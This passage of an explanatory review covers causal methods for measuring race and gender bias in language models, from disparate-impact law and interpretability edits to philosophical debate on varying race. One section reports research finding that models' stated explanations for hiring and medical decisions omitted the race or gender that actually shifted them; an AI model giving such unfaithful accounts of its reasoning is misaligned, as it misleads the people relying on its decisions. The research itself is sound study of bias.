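The US government has since moved towards the direct-effect rule. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment were unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News). Under the opinion, an employer would have to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and SAT scores would count as job-related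 unless someone showed otherwise. A plaintiff would also have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. Under that standard, most employers could probably exempt education.

The opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind the courts or repeal the statute. Other agencies have taken similar steps. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind its guidelines. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported that the department now treats school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* describes a similar decision by the Federal Trade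 Commission.

EU law also combines a ban on direct discrimination with justified exceptions for indirect effects. Directive 2006/54/EC, on equal treatment of women and men at work, defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of sex than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". A neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. "Necessary" is stricter than "convenient or helpful", so an employer might be able to justify a degree requirement under the Justice Department's opinion but not under the directive.

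Neither legal system counts every effect of sex as discrimination. Counterfactual fairness could even conflict with the ban on disparate treatment, because an AI system that adds a year of education to women's records treats applicants differently by sex. These laws mainly concern decisions about real people, so fictional applicants would matter legally when companies use them to test or train services.

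### When the model invents the education

Plečko points out that a language model that writes a whole profile uses its own equation for education. If the women in its profiles have less education than the men, the model has produced that difference. The usual argument for exempting education doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the education existed before the decision.

This undermines the premise about responsibility, because no university rejected these women. The premise about relevance may still hold, since it is reasonable for a graduate in a story to earn more than a non-graduate. So an exemption can justify the effect of education on salary, but the effect of sex on education needs its own justification.

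The direct-effect rule also becomes stricter if the analyst applies it to every attribute the model generates. The prompt supplies only sex and age, so no generated attribute comes between sex and education, and the whole effect of sex on education is direct. The $5,000 effect on salary through education therefore begins with a direct effect on education, which an analyst who applies the rule only to salary will miss.

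Accuracy could justify exempting education if women in the real population also have less education than men. But exempting education entirely would excuse a model that exaggerated the difference. An analyst could instead exempt education only up to its real-world effect. If education accounted for $1,000 of the gap in a survey and $5,000 in the stories, the extra $4,000 would count as bias.

If the analyst wants fictional women and men to have the same education, exempting education when judging salary makes no difference, because there is no education gap to affect salary. But if the prompt supplies real applicants' education, the model hasn't invented it, and the dispute over exempting education is the same as for any other system that makes decisions about people.

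### Choosing exemptions in practice

Okanović and colleagues' system for removing selected effects also lets the user name exempt variables for each attribute in a profile. A path is acceptable if it passes through at least one exempt variable. When education is exempt, the system keeps the two paths through education and removes the direct effect on salary and the path that runs only through employment.

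Some exemptions are harder to implement than others. Okanović and colleagues give a closure condition that guarantees the system can calculate the permitted effects. If a variable is exempt, each of its direct causes that the protected attribute affects must be exempt too. Exempting education alone meets this condition, because no other variable in the profile that influences education depends on sex. Exempting employment alone does not, because sex influences education, which in turn influences employment.

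Education would need two values for the same woman. Her actual education would influence her employment, since that path is exempt. But her salary would also depend directly on education, and that path isn't exempt, so the salary equation would need the education she would have had as a man. Data contain only one of these values for each person, so they can't show how the two are related.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and an additional assumption can replace it. The system relies on the assumption that people keep their rank, so a woman with more education than 70% of comparable women would, as a man, have more education than 70% of comparable men. This is plausible as an approximation, but nobody can check it for an individual.

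Okanović and colleagues tested an exemption for education on a synthetic population in which they knew the true effects. Women were 9.27 percentage points more likely than men to earn less than $50,000. After the system removed everything except the paths through education, the average gap across four language models was 4.15 points. The user's exemption allows a gap to remain, but the test doesn't show that all 4.15 points came through education.

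Other results from the same test suggest that the removal was incomplete. When the user asked to remove only the direct effect, that effect fell from 6.65 to 2.25 points. The exemption can't explain the remaining 2.25 points because it doesn't cover the direct effect. When the user asked to remove only the indirect effect, that effect rose from 6.96 to 7.26 points. The paths through education were exempt, but in this population sex also affects employment independently of education, and removing that path should have reduced the indirect effect.

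Removal without exemptions worked better, leaving gaps compatible with zero in all 20 comparisons, which covered Qwen3-4B, Llama 3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4-31B. For the last attribute in each profile, such as salary or diabetes, the average size of the gap fell from 6.56 to 0.54 points. The direct, indirect and spurious effects were each 0.40 points or less on average, so the small total did not come from large effects cancelling out.

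The system supplies the attributes and the language models only put them into words, so these results do not show that the models became less biased. In a related test without removal, the values in the finished stories matched the supplied ones 98.7% to 99.99% of the time. Four different models would give similar results under these conditions almost regardless of their own associations.

Those associations remained when the models generated the values themselves. With an ordinary prompt, their gaps on the last attribute differed from the reference data by 4.1 to 10.3 points on average, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 points when the system supplied values that matched the reference population.

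## Interventions on the model's internal components

In the salary example, education is a mediator because it lies between sex and pay in a population. Researchers who study the internals of language models also use "mediator" for a part of the network through which a cue in the prompt affects the output. As Okanović and colleagues point out, the causal model then describes the network's internal computation rather than relationships among people. Its variables are the numbers the network computes, and a researcher who has the weights (the values the network learned in training) knows every equation exactly and can set any variable, so the diagram needs no assumptions about society.

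A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of layers. The mediator can be a neuron, which contributes a single number within a layer, or an attention head, which carries information from one token to another. It can also be a direction, a weighted combination of activations that tracks a concept such as gender.

### Copying a component between two runs

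*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of analysis for gender bias. In its example, a model given the prompt "The nurse said that" assigns a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", so the odds of "he" to "she" are 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, which raises the odds to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the odds, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 = 92.6.

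To find out how much of this effect passes through one component, the researcher runs each prompt again with that component's value copied from the other run. The odds in the last two rows are invented.

| Prompt | Source of the component's value | Odds of "he" to "she" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Nurse | 0.14 | – |
| Man | Man | 13.1 | Total: 92.6 |
| Nurse | Man | 0.21 | Indirect: 0.5 |
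| Man | Nurse | 10.5 | Direct: 74 |

The indirect effect is the change in the model's output when only this component behaves as though the prompt had mentioned a man, and the direct effect is the change when everything except this component does. These are defined in the same way as natural effects for populations, but here the researcher can run the network with the component in one condition and the rest in the other, and observe the outcome for each sentence. The two effects need not add up to the total effect, although Vig and colleagues found that they nearly did for attention heads.

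### Results from GPT-2

Vig and colleagues mainly studied five versions of GPT-2, with 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used 2,873 sentences about professions to study neurons, and sentences from WinoBias and Winogender to study attention heads, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They changed "she" to "he" and measured the odds of "was screaming", which fits the farmer, against "was caring", which fits the nurse. On WinoBias, the total effect was 0.12 in the smallest model and 1.05 in the largest, compared with 0.07 in an untrained network.

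A small share of the components accounted for most of the effect. In the 117-million-parameter version, copying 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as copying all of them, and copying 4% of the neurons had as much effect as copying every neuron. The important heads were in the middle layers, while more than half of the important neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

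Copying all the neurons in this model at once had an effect of 112.3, but the effects of copying them separately added up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons reinforce each other, but much of the difference could come from measuring effects as ratios. If 400 neurons each raised the odds by 1%, their separate effects would add up to 4. Together they would multiply the odds by about 54, an effect of 53, even if no neuron changed another's influence.

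Later work showed that such a map may not apply to a retrained model. *What Changed?* (2022) applied the method to debiased GPT-2 models and found that the most influential attention heads were in different layers in different models.

### Locating race and gender in newer models

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, changed the gender of the patients a model described by copying in activations from another prompt. When they asked OLMo-7B-Instruct to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients were women. They then took the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male", doubled it, and used it to replace one activation for the name of the disease, after which the model described only men. Race was harder to change, and the intervention worked best when they replaced activations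 in several neighbouring layers.

They also tested whether the assigned identity affected a medical judgement. They removed gendered words from 1,000 hospital notes about patients with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often when they inserted the activation for "Female" instead of "Male", and 8.3 points more often for "Black" than for "White".

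Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found that race and ethnicity were represented across many neurons in three other models. Some neurons corresponded to group labels and others to countries, languages or surnames. The researchers had the models guess patients' race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country of origin. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing and amplifying the neurons associated with explicit Asian labels corrected about 80% of these errors.

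This success is less impressive than it looks because the prompt offered only three answers. Suppressing "Asian" left the model with White and Black, so it could have reached the right answer by elimination. The intervention might also make the model misclassify Asian patients.

### Removing demographic information from decisions

The strongest evidence that an internal edit can reduce bias in decisions comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and instructed the models not to discriminate. The instructions worked in simple prompts. But when they added details such as a company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points and consistently favoured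 Black and female candidates.

To remove them, Karvonen and Marks calculated the average difference between activations for White and Black names, and between those for men and women, in a separate set of synthetic prompts. Each difference gives a direction u. They then changed every activation v to

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If White names averaged 6 on the race direction and Black names 2, the edit would move every activation to 4. Karvonen and Marks applied it to every token in every layer.

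In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the résumé indicated race only through membership of a college's alumni network. In earlier work, Nguyen and Tan roughly halved racial bias in two small models, but their edit generalised poorly to differently worded prompts.

Medical decisions have proved more difficult. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as thousands of features, ideally with one meaning each. In two Gemma-2 models, one feature responded to mentions of Black identity and also to cocaine use and incarceration. Setting it to zero reduced the share of Black patients in one model's invented stories about cocaine abuse from 88% to 46%, while telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced it only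 to 64%.

The results reversed when the models answered questions about hospital notes and pain treatment. Stating that a patient was Black instead of White shifted the log-odds of "yes" by 0.15 to 0.51, depending on the task. Removing all the features the researchers had identified as racial left this gap unchanged in three of five tests. In the other two, the gap fell from 0.51 to 0.46 for uterine fibroids and from 0.18 to 0.15 for gestational hypertension. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

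Internal edits worked better than instructions in realistic hiring prompts, but worse in realistic medical ones. Ahsan and Wallace removed only seven or nine features, whereas Karvonen and Marks shifted a direction that could combine information from many features. Editing five layers instead of one did not help Ahsan and Wallace, so the number of layers alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race is mixed up with medical concepts in these tasks. Neither team tested the other's method on its own task, so it remains unclear why their results differ.

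### Values that the network would not produce

A researcher who can set any activation can also set one to a value that never occurs in use. For example, in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applicants with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. They then added the average difference in activations between Black and White names to the activations for 32 approved White applicants. In some middle layers, this turned nearly all the approvals into denials, but only when they multiplied the difference by 40.

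The natural difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so the multiplied version was about 40%. Changing a name would not shift the activations that far. A smaller multiplier of 10 was enough when they took the difference from a late layer and inserted it into a middle one. But the difference is much larger in later layers, so the smaller multiplier did not necessarily produce a smaller shift.

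As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the test with pairs of names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. But these differences were also much smaller, and the researchers applied the same range of multipliers to them. Scaling both sets of differences to the same length would have made the comparison fairer. In Qwen2.5-14B, the effect was reversed, and pushing Black applicants towards the White average changed the most decisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the push made the output incoherent.

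Other studies have the same problem to a lesser degree. In OLMo, copying the "Male" activation at its normal strength did not reliably change the patient's gender. Doubling the activation might also explain why race changed depression risk by 8.3 points with inserted activations but by 4.3 points with a label in the prompt, though the two tests used different wordings. Ahsan and colleagues checked that the edited model's patient descriptions remained fluent, but fluent text does not show that the internal state was normal.

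Setting a component to zero can be just as artificial. In the example with averages of 6 and 2, zero is outside the usual range, but the midpoint, 4, is within it. Karvonen and Marks found that the Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers when the demographic directions were set to zero, so they used the midpoint instead.

### Components that stand in for each other

An intervention on one component can also be misleading if another component has the same effect. Suppose that either of two neurons can lower a résumé's score by 3 points, but activating both lowers it no further. A name typical of group 1 activates both. Turning off either one leaves the score unchanged, so each appears irrelevant. Copying either one's activation into the run with the other name lowers the score by 3 points, so each appears to cause the whole effect. Only turning off both shows that they are interchangeable.

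In the test by Hu and colleagues, intervening on neurons associated with countries and languages changed fewer answers than intervening on neurons associated with explicit racial labels, even in Llama, where the country and language neurons were more active. The researchers suggest that other parts of the network partly compensated. They did not measure those parts after the intervention, so it is also possible that the neurons they selected had little influence. A model may therefore still use race even if an intervention like this doesn't change its answers.

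### Gender and race in legitimate uses

The total effect that Vig and colleagues measured includes a language model's ability to use information about gender correctly, which it needs to continue "The man said that" with "he". If a model gave "he" and "she" equal odds after "nurse" but kept its odds of 13.1 after "man", it would have no stereotype about nurses by their definition, but its total effect would still be 12.1. Earlier research had identified one of the most influential attention heads in their WinoBias test as a head that links pronouns to the people they refer to. Disabling this head might reduce the measured bias by making the model worse at understanding sentences.

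The overlap matters more in medicine, where removing information about gender or race could make a diagnosis less accurate as well as less stereotyped. Ahsan and colleagues could make the model treat patients as male by copying an activation from the word "prostate" in "prostate cancer", so the model used related information for a patient's gender and for a disease that depends on sex. The feature for Black identity that Ahsan and Wallace found was also active for gestational hypertension, which is more common among Black patients.

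Editing a model for hiring seems to weaken its other abilities less. After the edit by Karvonen and Marks, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.71 for Gemma-3-12B. MMLU is not designed to test pronoun agreement, so a small drop does not show that the models kept this ability. An employer could keep any such loss from affecting other tasks by applying the edit only when the model screens résumés.

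### From internal differences to harm

A large internal difference does not necessarily reach a model's output, which is what affects users. In the mortgage test, the internal difference between White and Black names grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Only 22 of the 1,500 pairs received different decisions, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing outputs is not enough, but their evidence of unfair decisions in this experiment comes from internal states they created.

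Internal measurements can give the wrong direction for a change in bias. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and human preferences. This training raised women's hiring rate relative to men's by about 11% and Black candidates' rate relative to White candidates' by 8%, but lowered disabled candidates' relative rate by 5%. For one model, Olmo-3-32B, the paper also estimated how the training changed each group's internal contribution to the hiring decision. Averaged over layers, the change was positive for all three groups, including disabled candidates (+0.049), so an auditor who had only the average would have expected disabled candidates to benefit. In the final layer, however, the change for disability was negative (−0.083).

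Internal tests are more useful for explaining a gap an auditor has already found in the outputs, and for checking whether an edit closes it. They can also reveal an influence that the model's explanations omit. When Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the feature for Black identity, their two models classified far more patients as at risk of becoming belligerent, but none of the explanations mentioned race. Paired prompts can reveal the same omission. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no explanation that acknowledged either.

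Outsiders can't run these tests if they have only what Dobriban calls black-box access to a model. Karvonen and Marks measured hiring gaps in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but could apply their edit only to open models. An employer who uses a commercial model can test its decisions by changing applicants' names, but needs the developer's help to find or remove the cause of a gap inside the network.

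## Whether race or gender can be varied on its own

An auditor who swaps a name on a résumé, replaces "male" with "female" in a prompt or shifts a direction inside a network assumes they can change race or gender and leave everything else as it was. Some philosophers and legal scholars think this assumption is based on a misunderstanding of what race and gender are. If they are right, more careful editing can't solve the problem, because there is no such thing as changing only race or gender.

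### The older objection about manipulation

An older objection is that nobody can change a person's race. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland restricted causes to "things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments", which include drugs but seemingly not a person's race.

Pearl and others answer that something can be a cause even if nobody has a way of setting it. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) gives the example of smoking. No ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but it is clear what the experiment would involve, and it is less clear what an experiment on race would involve. Weinberger discusses an imaginary one that alters a fetus's genes so that the child grows up as a member of another race. Even if this were possible, it would not show whether an employer discriminated last week, because the person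 would have led a different life and might never have applied for the job.

Weinberger adds that the difficulty is often that there are too many possible interventions rather than none. A researcher could change a person's appearance, how others see that person, or whether the society has racial disparities, and each change would have different effects.

This objection is weak against an audit of a language model, because the auditor changes text rather than a person. The newer objection is about what race is, so it would apply even to someone with unlimited power to intervene.

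### The modularity argument

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, developed the newer objection for sex. Mossé and colleagues, who disagree with it, restate it for race as an argument with three premises:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes others to treat her worse.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is modular, meaning that someone can set it without thereby setting another variable in the model.
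3. Race is a social construction, partly made up of the traits that causal models list as its effects, so it is not modular.
4. Therefore, causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

The first premise matches ordinary usage and much of the law. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about a man fired for being gay, the US Supreme Court said its test for causation was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

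An intervention replaces one equation in the model and leaves the others alone, so it must be possible to change any one variable while holding the others fixed. A model that contained both an object's colour and its exact shade would break this rule, because a red object can't be turned blue while its shade stays crimson.

Suppose a résumé has the name "Jamal" and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington. In a typical causal diagram, arrows run from race to name and education. To find the direct effect of race, an analyst changes race from Black to White and holds "Jamal" and "Howard University" fixed. But if such names and universities are part of what it means to be Black in the United States, the analyst is trying to change race while holding parts of it fixed. The name and the university would also mean something different on a White applicant's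 résumé.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call the relation between a category and its parts constitutive, not causal. A cause comes before its effect, as when someone throws a rock and a window breaks. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom together are a water molecule, so they do not cause it. Removing one hydrogen atom leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. If a diagram with an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" is modular, every Catholic could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue, and "Catholic" would still mean what it means now and have all its other effects. They accept that an individual can be a Catholic without going to Mass, but they argue that the category would not be the same without the Mass. They argue similarly about the Berkeley admissions data, where Pearl's diagram has an arrow from sex to the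 choice of department. In their view, the expectation that men study mathematics is part of what sex means in our society, so holding the department fixed doesn't isolate sex.

They also argue that a physical trait alone could not explain why discrimination is a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer might reject everyone with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be irrational and unkind, but it would not resemble sex discrimination unless earlobes also affected what people expected of each other and which careers they encouraged each other to pursue. The direct effect therefore gets its moral importance from the "indirect effects" that an analyst sets aside.

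The earlobe example convincingly explains why some traits deserve legal protection, but it does not show that a trait's social role is part of the trait. Weinberger accepts that only history and sociology can explain what makes racial discrimination especially bad. But once a society has decided which categories to protect, a counterfactual test can show whether someone responded to one of them.

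### Thick and thin constructionism

Someone can agree that race is a social construction and still reject the third premise. On the "thin" view, appearance and ancestry alone determine a person's race, although society gives them their importance. Names and universities are then consequences of race, and an analyst can vary them separately from race. On the "thick" view, social facts also make up a person's race. The philosopher Paul Taylor, for example, includes conditions of employment, insurance and housing.

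An obvious objection to the thick view is that a Black person does not become White by moving to a White neighbourhood. Mossé and colleagues reply that no single trait has to be decisive when there are so many. They add that the thin view makes it hard to describe people who pass as members of another race, or whose classification changes when they move.

Leavitt combines parts of both views. A racial category includes the traits that people associate with it, but membership depends on descent, real or presumed. A White man called Jamal with a degree from Howard is therefore possible, though unusual, and a researcher can pair either race with any résumé. This seems the better description of individual cases, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves allow something similar for Catholics who skip Mass. Their point about the category matters more for large changes. If researchers flooded a city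 with applications from people called Jamal, recruiters might come to see the name differently, but an ordinary audit is too small to have that effect.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask how anyone could judge the claim that a bank would have lent money to an applicant called Nora if she had not been Latina. If races do not exist, there is nothing to vary. If race is a social construction worth keeping only as a means of fighting injustice, they doubt that it makes sense to vary it for other purposes. They reject the remaining theory, that race is a biological attribute, as scientifically outdated.

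Their second step is weak, because history can create a category that a bank then responds to. They also misdescribe counterfactual fairness, the criterion of Kusner and colleagues, as keeping everything about Nora the same except her race. The criterion keeps the noise terms the same and recalculates whatever depends on race. Their description better fits a test that changes one word in a prompt.

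Kasirzadeh and Smart are more convincing when they say that the answer depends on which imaginary Nora is the right comparison. A White Nora with the same income might also be denied the loan, while one with an income typical of White applicants might get it. They recommend that designers state which theory of race they are using, whom they consulted about it and what they mean by a similar person.

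### Perceived race as the cause

The most popular reply, proposed by James Greiner and Donald Rubin in 2011, is that the cause is the decision-maker's perception of race. An employer can respond only to what she perceives, and a researcher can change her perception by changing the name or photograph on an application. The applicant's schooling and work history are already complete when the employer first sees the application, so the researcher can keep them the same without assuming anything about how race affected them.

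Weinberger objects that perceived race can't simply replace race in a causal diagram. One employer's perception of an applicant's race may explain a rejection, but it can't explain why the applicant has fewer qualifications. The objection therefore limits the use of perceived race but doesn't rule it out for analyzing a single decision.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) raise a more serious objection in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick. In one version the woman has a pointed hat and a warty nose, and in the other she has neither. The first audience sees a witch casting a spell, and the second sees a woman talking to herself with a branch in her hand. The movements are identical, but the hat and nose change what the audience takes them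 to be.

They argue that race works in the same way, citing psychological research in which people were more likely to interpret a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. Suppose a prosecutor reads two arrest files that differ only in the arrestee's race. Making the files the same in one respect makes the arrestees seem different in another. If both arrests took place in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn, the prosecutor would expect a Black arrestee there but not a White one. A clean record also means something different for each arrestee if the police are more likely to arrest one of them.

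Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a researcher must decide which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, and that this is a moral decision rather than a statistical one. They apply this to a 2022 study which found that prosecutors charged Black and White arrestees at similar rates when their arrest records were similar. The researchers took the result as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that it is evidence against discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat equal arrest records equally. Someone who thinks prosecutors should take discriminatory policing into account would expect them to give less weight to a Black arrestee's previous arrests.

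None of this makes the experiment incoherent. Let D be the race stated in the file, X the rest of the text and Y the prosecutor's decision. The equation Y = f(D, X) allows the effect of an arrest record to depend on race in any way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to calling this an interaction between two things, because they think the record has no meaning apart from the person's race, and they write the two as a single variable, DX. But if X refers to the words in the file, both notations describe the same two files and give the same measured difference. Under their argument, a researcher may call that difference the effect of the stated race on readers of the same text, but not the effect of race on readers who perceive everything else as equal.

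### Signals and bundles

In reply, Weinberger keeps race in the causal model but has the researcher change a signal of it. In the real world, the signal S depends on the category C. The researcher changes S from the value it would have under one category to the value it would have under the other, and measures the outcome Y. People must recognise the signal as a sign of the category. In their résumé experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately Black names, because survey respondents did not identify them as Black names.

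The authenticity of paintings provides an analogy. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can test how authenticity affects the price by telling buyers that an original is a forgery. The value of authenticity is a social convention, but being authentic still differs from having a certificate. Weinberger thinks race can likewise be a status society assigns to people and still be distinct from the names and features that reveal it.

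Mossé and colleagues respond that this reply works only if every trait that might be part of race is instead a signal of race. If names, universities, wealth and social subordination are all signals, little remains of race except appearance and ancestry. The reply therefore rejects the thick view instead of showing how a causal model could accommodate it, which is a disadvantage only if one finds the thick view convincing.

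Varying gender on its own also has a practical limit, which Weinberger acknowledges. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics commissioned a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some thought he smiled too much. This doesn't show that there was no bias against Clinton, because people react differently to a man's smile. But if the actor smiles less, he might also need to change his voice, posture and jokes, and it is unclear where the changes should stop. Weinberger thinks that causal claims lose their meaning when the list of signals to change has no end. Tests that change only the name on a short résumé avoid this problem, but tests that use long conversations with a chatbot may not.

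The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed another reply in 2016. They describe race as a "bundle of sticks", meaning a set of elements such as name, skin colour and neighbourhood. Researchers can change one element at a time and make claims only about that element. Their approach treats race as a social construction and doesn't require a separate variable for race itself.

Treating race as a bundle of parts that can be varied separately does little to explain how the parts relate to the whole. Weinberger points out that researchers replace "Greg" with "Jamal" because of what "Jamal" conveys about race, and that calling the name a part of race doesn't explain that choice. Leavitt adds that studying the parts separately leaves out the effect of the category as a whole. The separate effects can't simply be added up if, for example, a model reacts to "Howard University" only when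 the applicant's name is Jamal.

### Race as a higher-level description

All three replies put race, or a substitute for it, in the same model as names and education. Mossé and colleagues use two models instead. Their example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. In a detailed model, the object's shade determines whether the bird pecks. In a simpler model, its colour does. An alignment map, written τ, translates one into the other:

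τ(crimson) = τ(scarlet) = red
τ(cyan) = τ(turquoise) = blue.

The map is causally consistent if two procedures always give the same result. The first is to change the shade, observe whether the bird pecks, and translate the result into the simpler model. The second is to translate the change of shade into a change of colour and make that change in the simpler model. The results match if the bird pecks at every shade of red and no shade of blue, but not if it pecks only at scarlet, because the effect of making the object red then depends on the shade.

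Colour and shade can't vary independently, but that is no longer a problem, since each model is modular on its own. Mossé and colleagues treat race in the same way. The detailed model contains names, ancestry, education and so on, and the alignment assigns a race to each combination of them. To set a person's race is to change enough of these traits for the alignment to give a different result. Someone who holds the thick view can then say that race causes worse treatment, which blocks the argument's conclusion. An audit measures this effect if

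P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂)),

where the two résumés differ only in the name.

It is a strong assumption that different ways of changing race have the same effect. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" and changing "Harvard" to "Howard" would both tend to change the race that a reader associates with a résumé. Suppose a language model lowers the score by 3 points after the first change and by 8 after the second. Then "change the applicant's race" has no single effect, just as "make the object red" has no single effect on a bird that pecks only at scarlet. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, in which the average effect is very close to nearly all the individual effects, but the average of 5.5 points here is not close to either one.

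In tests of language models by Tonneau and colleagues, names, labels, dialect and earlier conversations often produced racial gaps in opposite directions. An alignment that defined race broadly, by combining all of them into one variable, would not be causally consistent for those models. One that combined only names and labels might be more consistent, because their effects were similar.

Mossé and colleagues also distinguish what belongs to a category from what a test should vary. Suppose researchers send a man and a woman to identical job interviews, both wearing skirts. If every trait held fixed had to be separate from gender, this design would imply that clothing had nothing to do with gender. With an abstraction, researchers can accept that clothing is part of gender and still hold it fixed, so that they can compare how interviewers treat women who follow convention and men who don't.

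The *Bostock* judges disagreed about such a choice. The majority compared the fired man with a woman who was also attracted to men, who would have kept her job. The dissenters compared him with a woman who was attracted to women, who would also have been fired. The abstraction framework makes the choice explicit but does not determine which comparison is right.

### Two effects of race from one experiment

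Leavitt questions a different assumption, that estimating an effect of race requires holding everything else equal. In one French experiment, researchers tried to isolate the effect of religion by comparing a Muslim and a Christian job applicant who both had Senegalese origins. But the public debate in France is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin. The experiment made a clear comparison, but between two applicants who were not typical of either group.

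Let z be the racial signal in a file, 0 or 1, and v the rest of the file. Let y(z, v) be the average response of the decision-makers to that file. The all-else-equal effect is

Σ [y(1, v) − y(0, v)] × ρ(v),

where ρ is one set of weights for both groups and the sum covers every version of v. The within-race effect is

Σ y(1, v) × q₁(v) − Σ y(0, v) × q₀(v),

where q₁ and q₀ are the distributions of the other traits within each group. The all-else-equal effect compares identical profiles and then averages, whereas the within-race effect averages over each group's own profiles and then compares. Researchers can also hold some traits fixed and let others vary. In a study of police violence, for example, they might hold fixed whether a civilian carries a weapon but let clothing and neighbourhood vary with race.

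A single randomised experiment can recover all of these effects. If researchers randomly assign files that cover every combination of z and v, they can estimate y(z, v) for each one, and each effect is a different weighted sum of those estimates. Valid inference depends on every decision-maker having the same chance of receiving each file. Researchers usually also make race independent of the other traits in the files. This selects the all-else-equal effect, provided that they take their weights from the design, as they usually do. They describe it as another way of removing confounding, but Leavitt shows that it doesn't reduce bias in the estimates.

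Leavitt reanalysed an experiment by Zárate and colleagues (2024) in which Hispanic adults in the United States heard a politician's speech and rated him from 0 to 1. The politician was either Josh Martin, described as White, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. The reanalysis used the two versions of the speech that included some Spanish, one with an American accent and one with a native accent. The weights came from US House candidates who had advertised in Spanish.

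| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the White candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating of the Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of White candidates who use this accent | 96% | 4% |
| Share of Hispanic candidates who use this accent | 17% | 83% |
| Common weight | 48% | 52% |

With the common weights, the effect of being Hispanic is 0.48 × 0 + 0.52 × (−0.01), or about −0.01 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.03). With each group's own weights, the Hispanic candidate's average is 0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62 = 0.60 and the White candidate's is 0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63 = 0.50, so the within-race effect is 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15). The same data therefore show no preference for Hispanic candidates with the common weights, but a clear preference with each group's own weights.

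A sceptic could say that the second result has nothing to do with race. The two candidates received almost the same rating whenever they had the same accent, so the whole 0.10 comes from the accent, and a White candidate with a native accent would have benefited just as much. Leavitt answers that Hispanic candidates who campaign in Spanish mostly have a native accent, and that comparing them with White candidates who share it gives a rare combination more than half the weight. Both descriptions fit the data, but they differ over whether the accent is part of the category.

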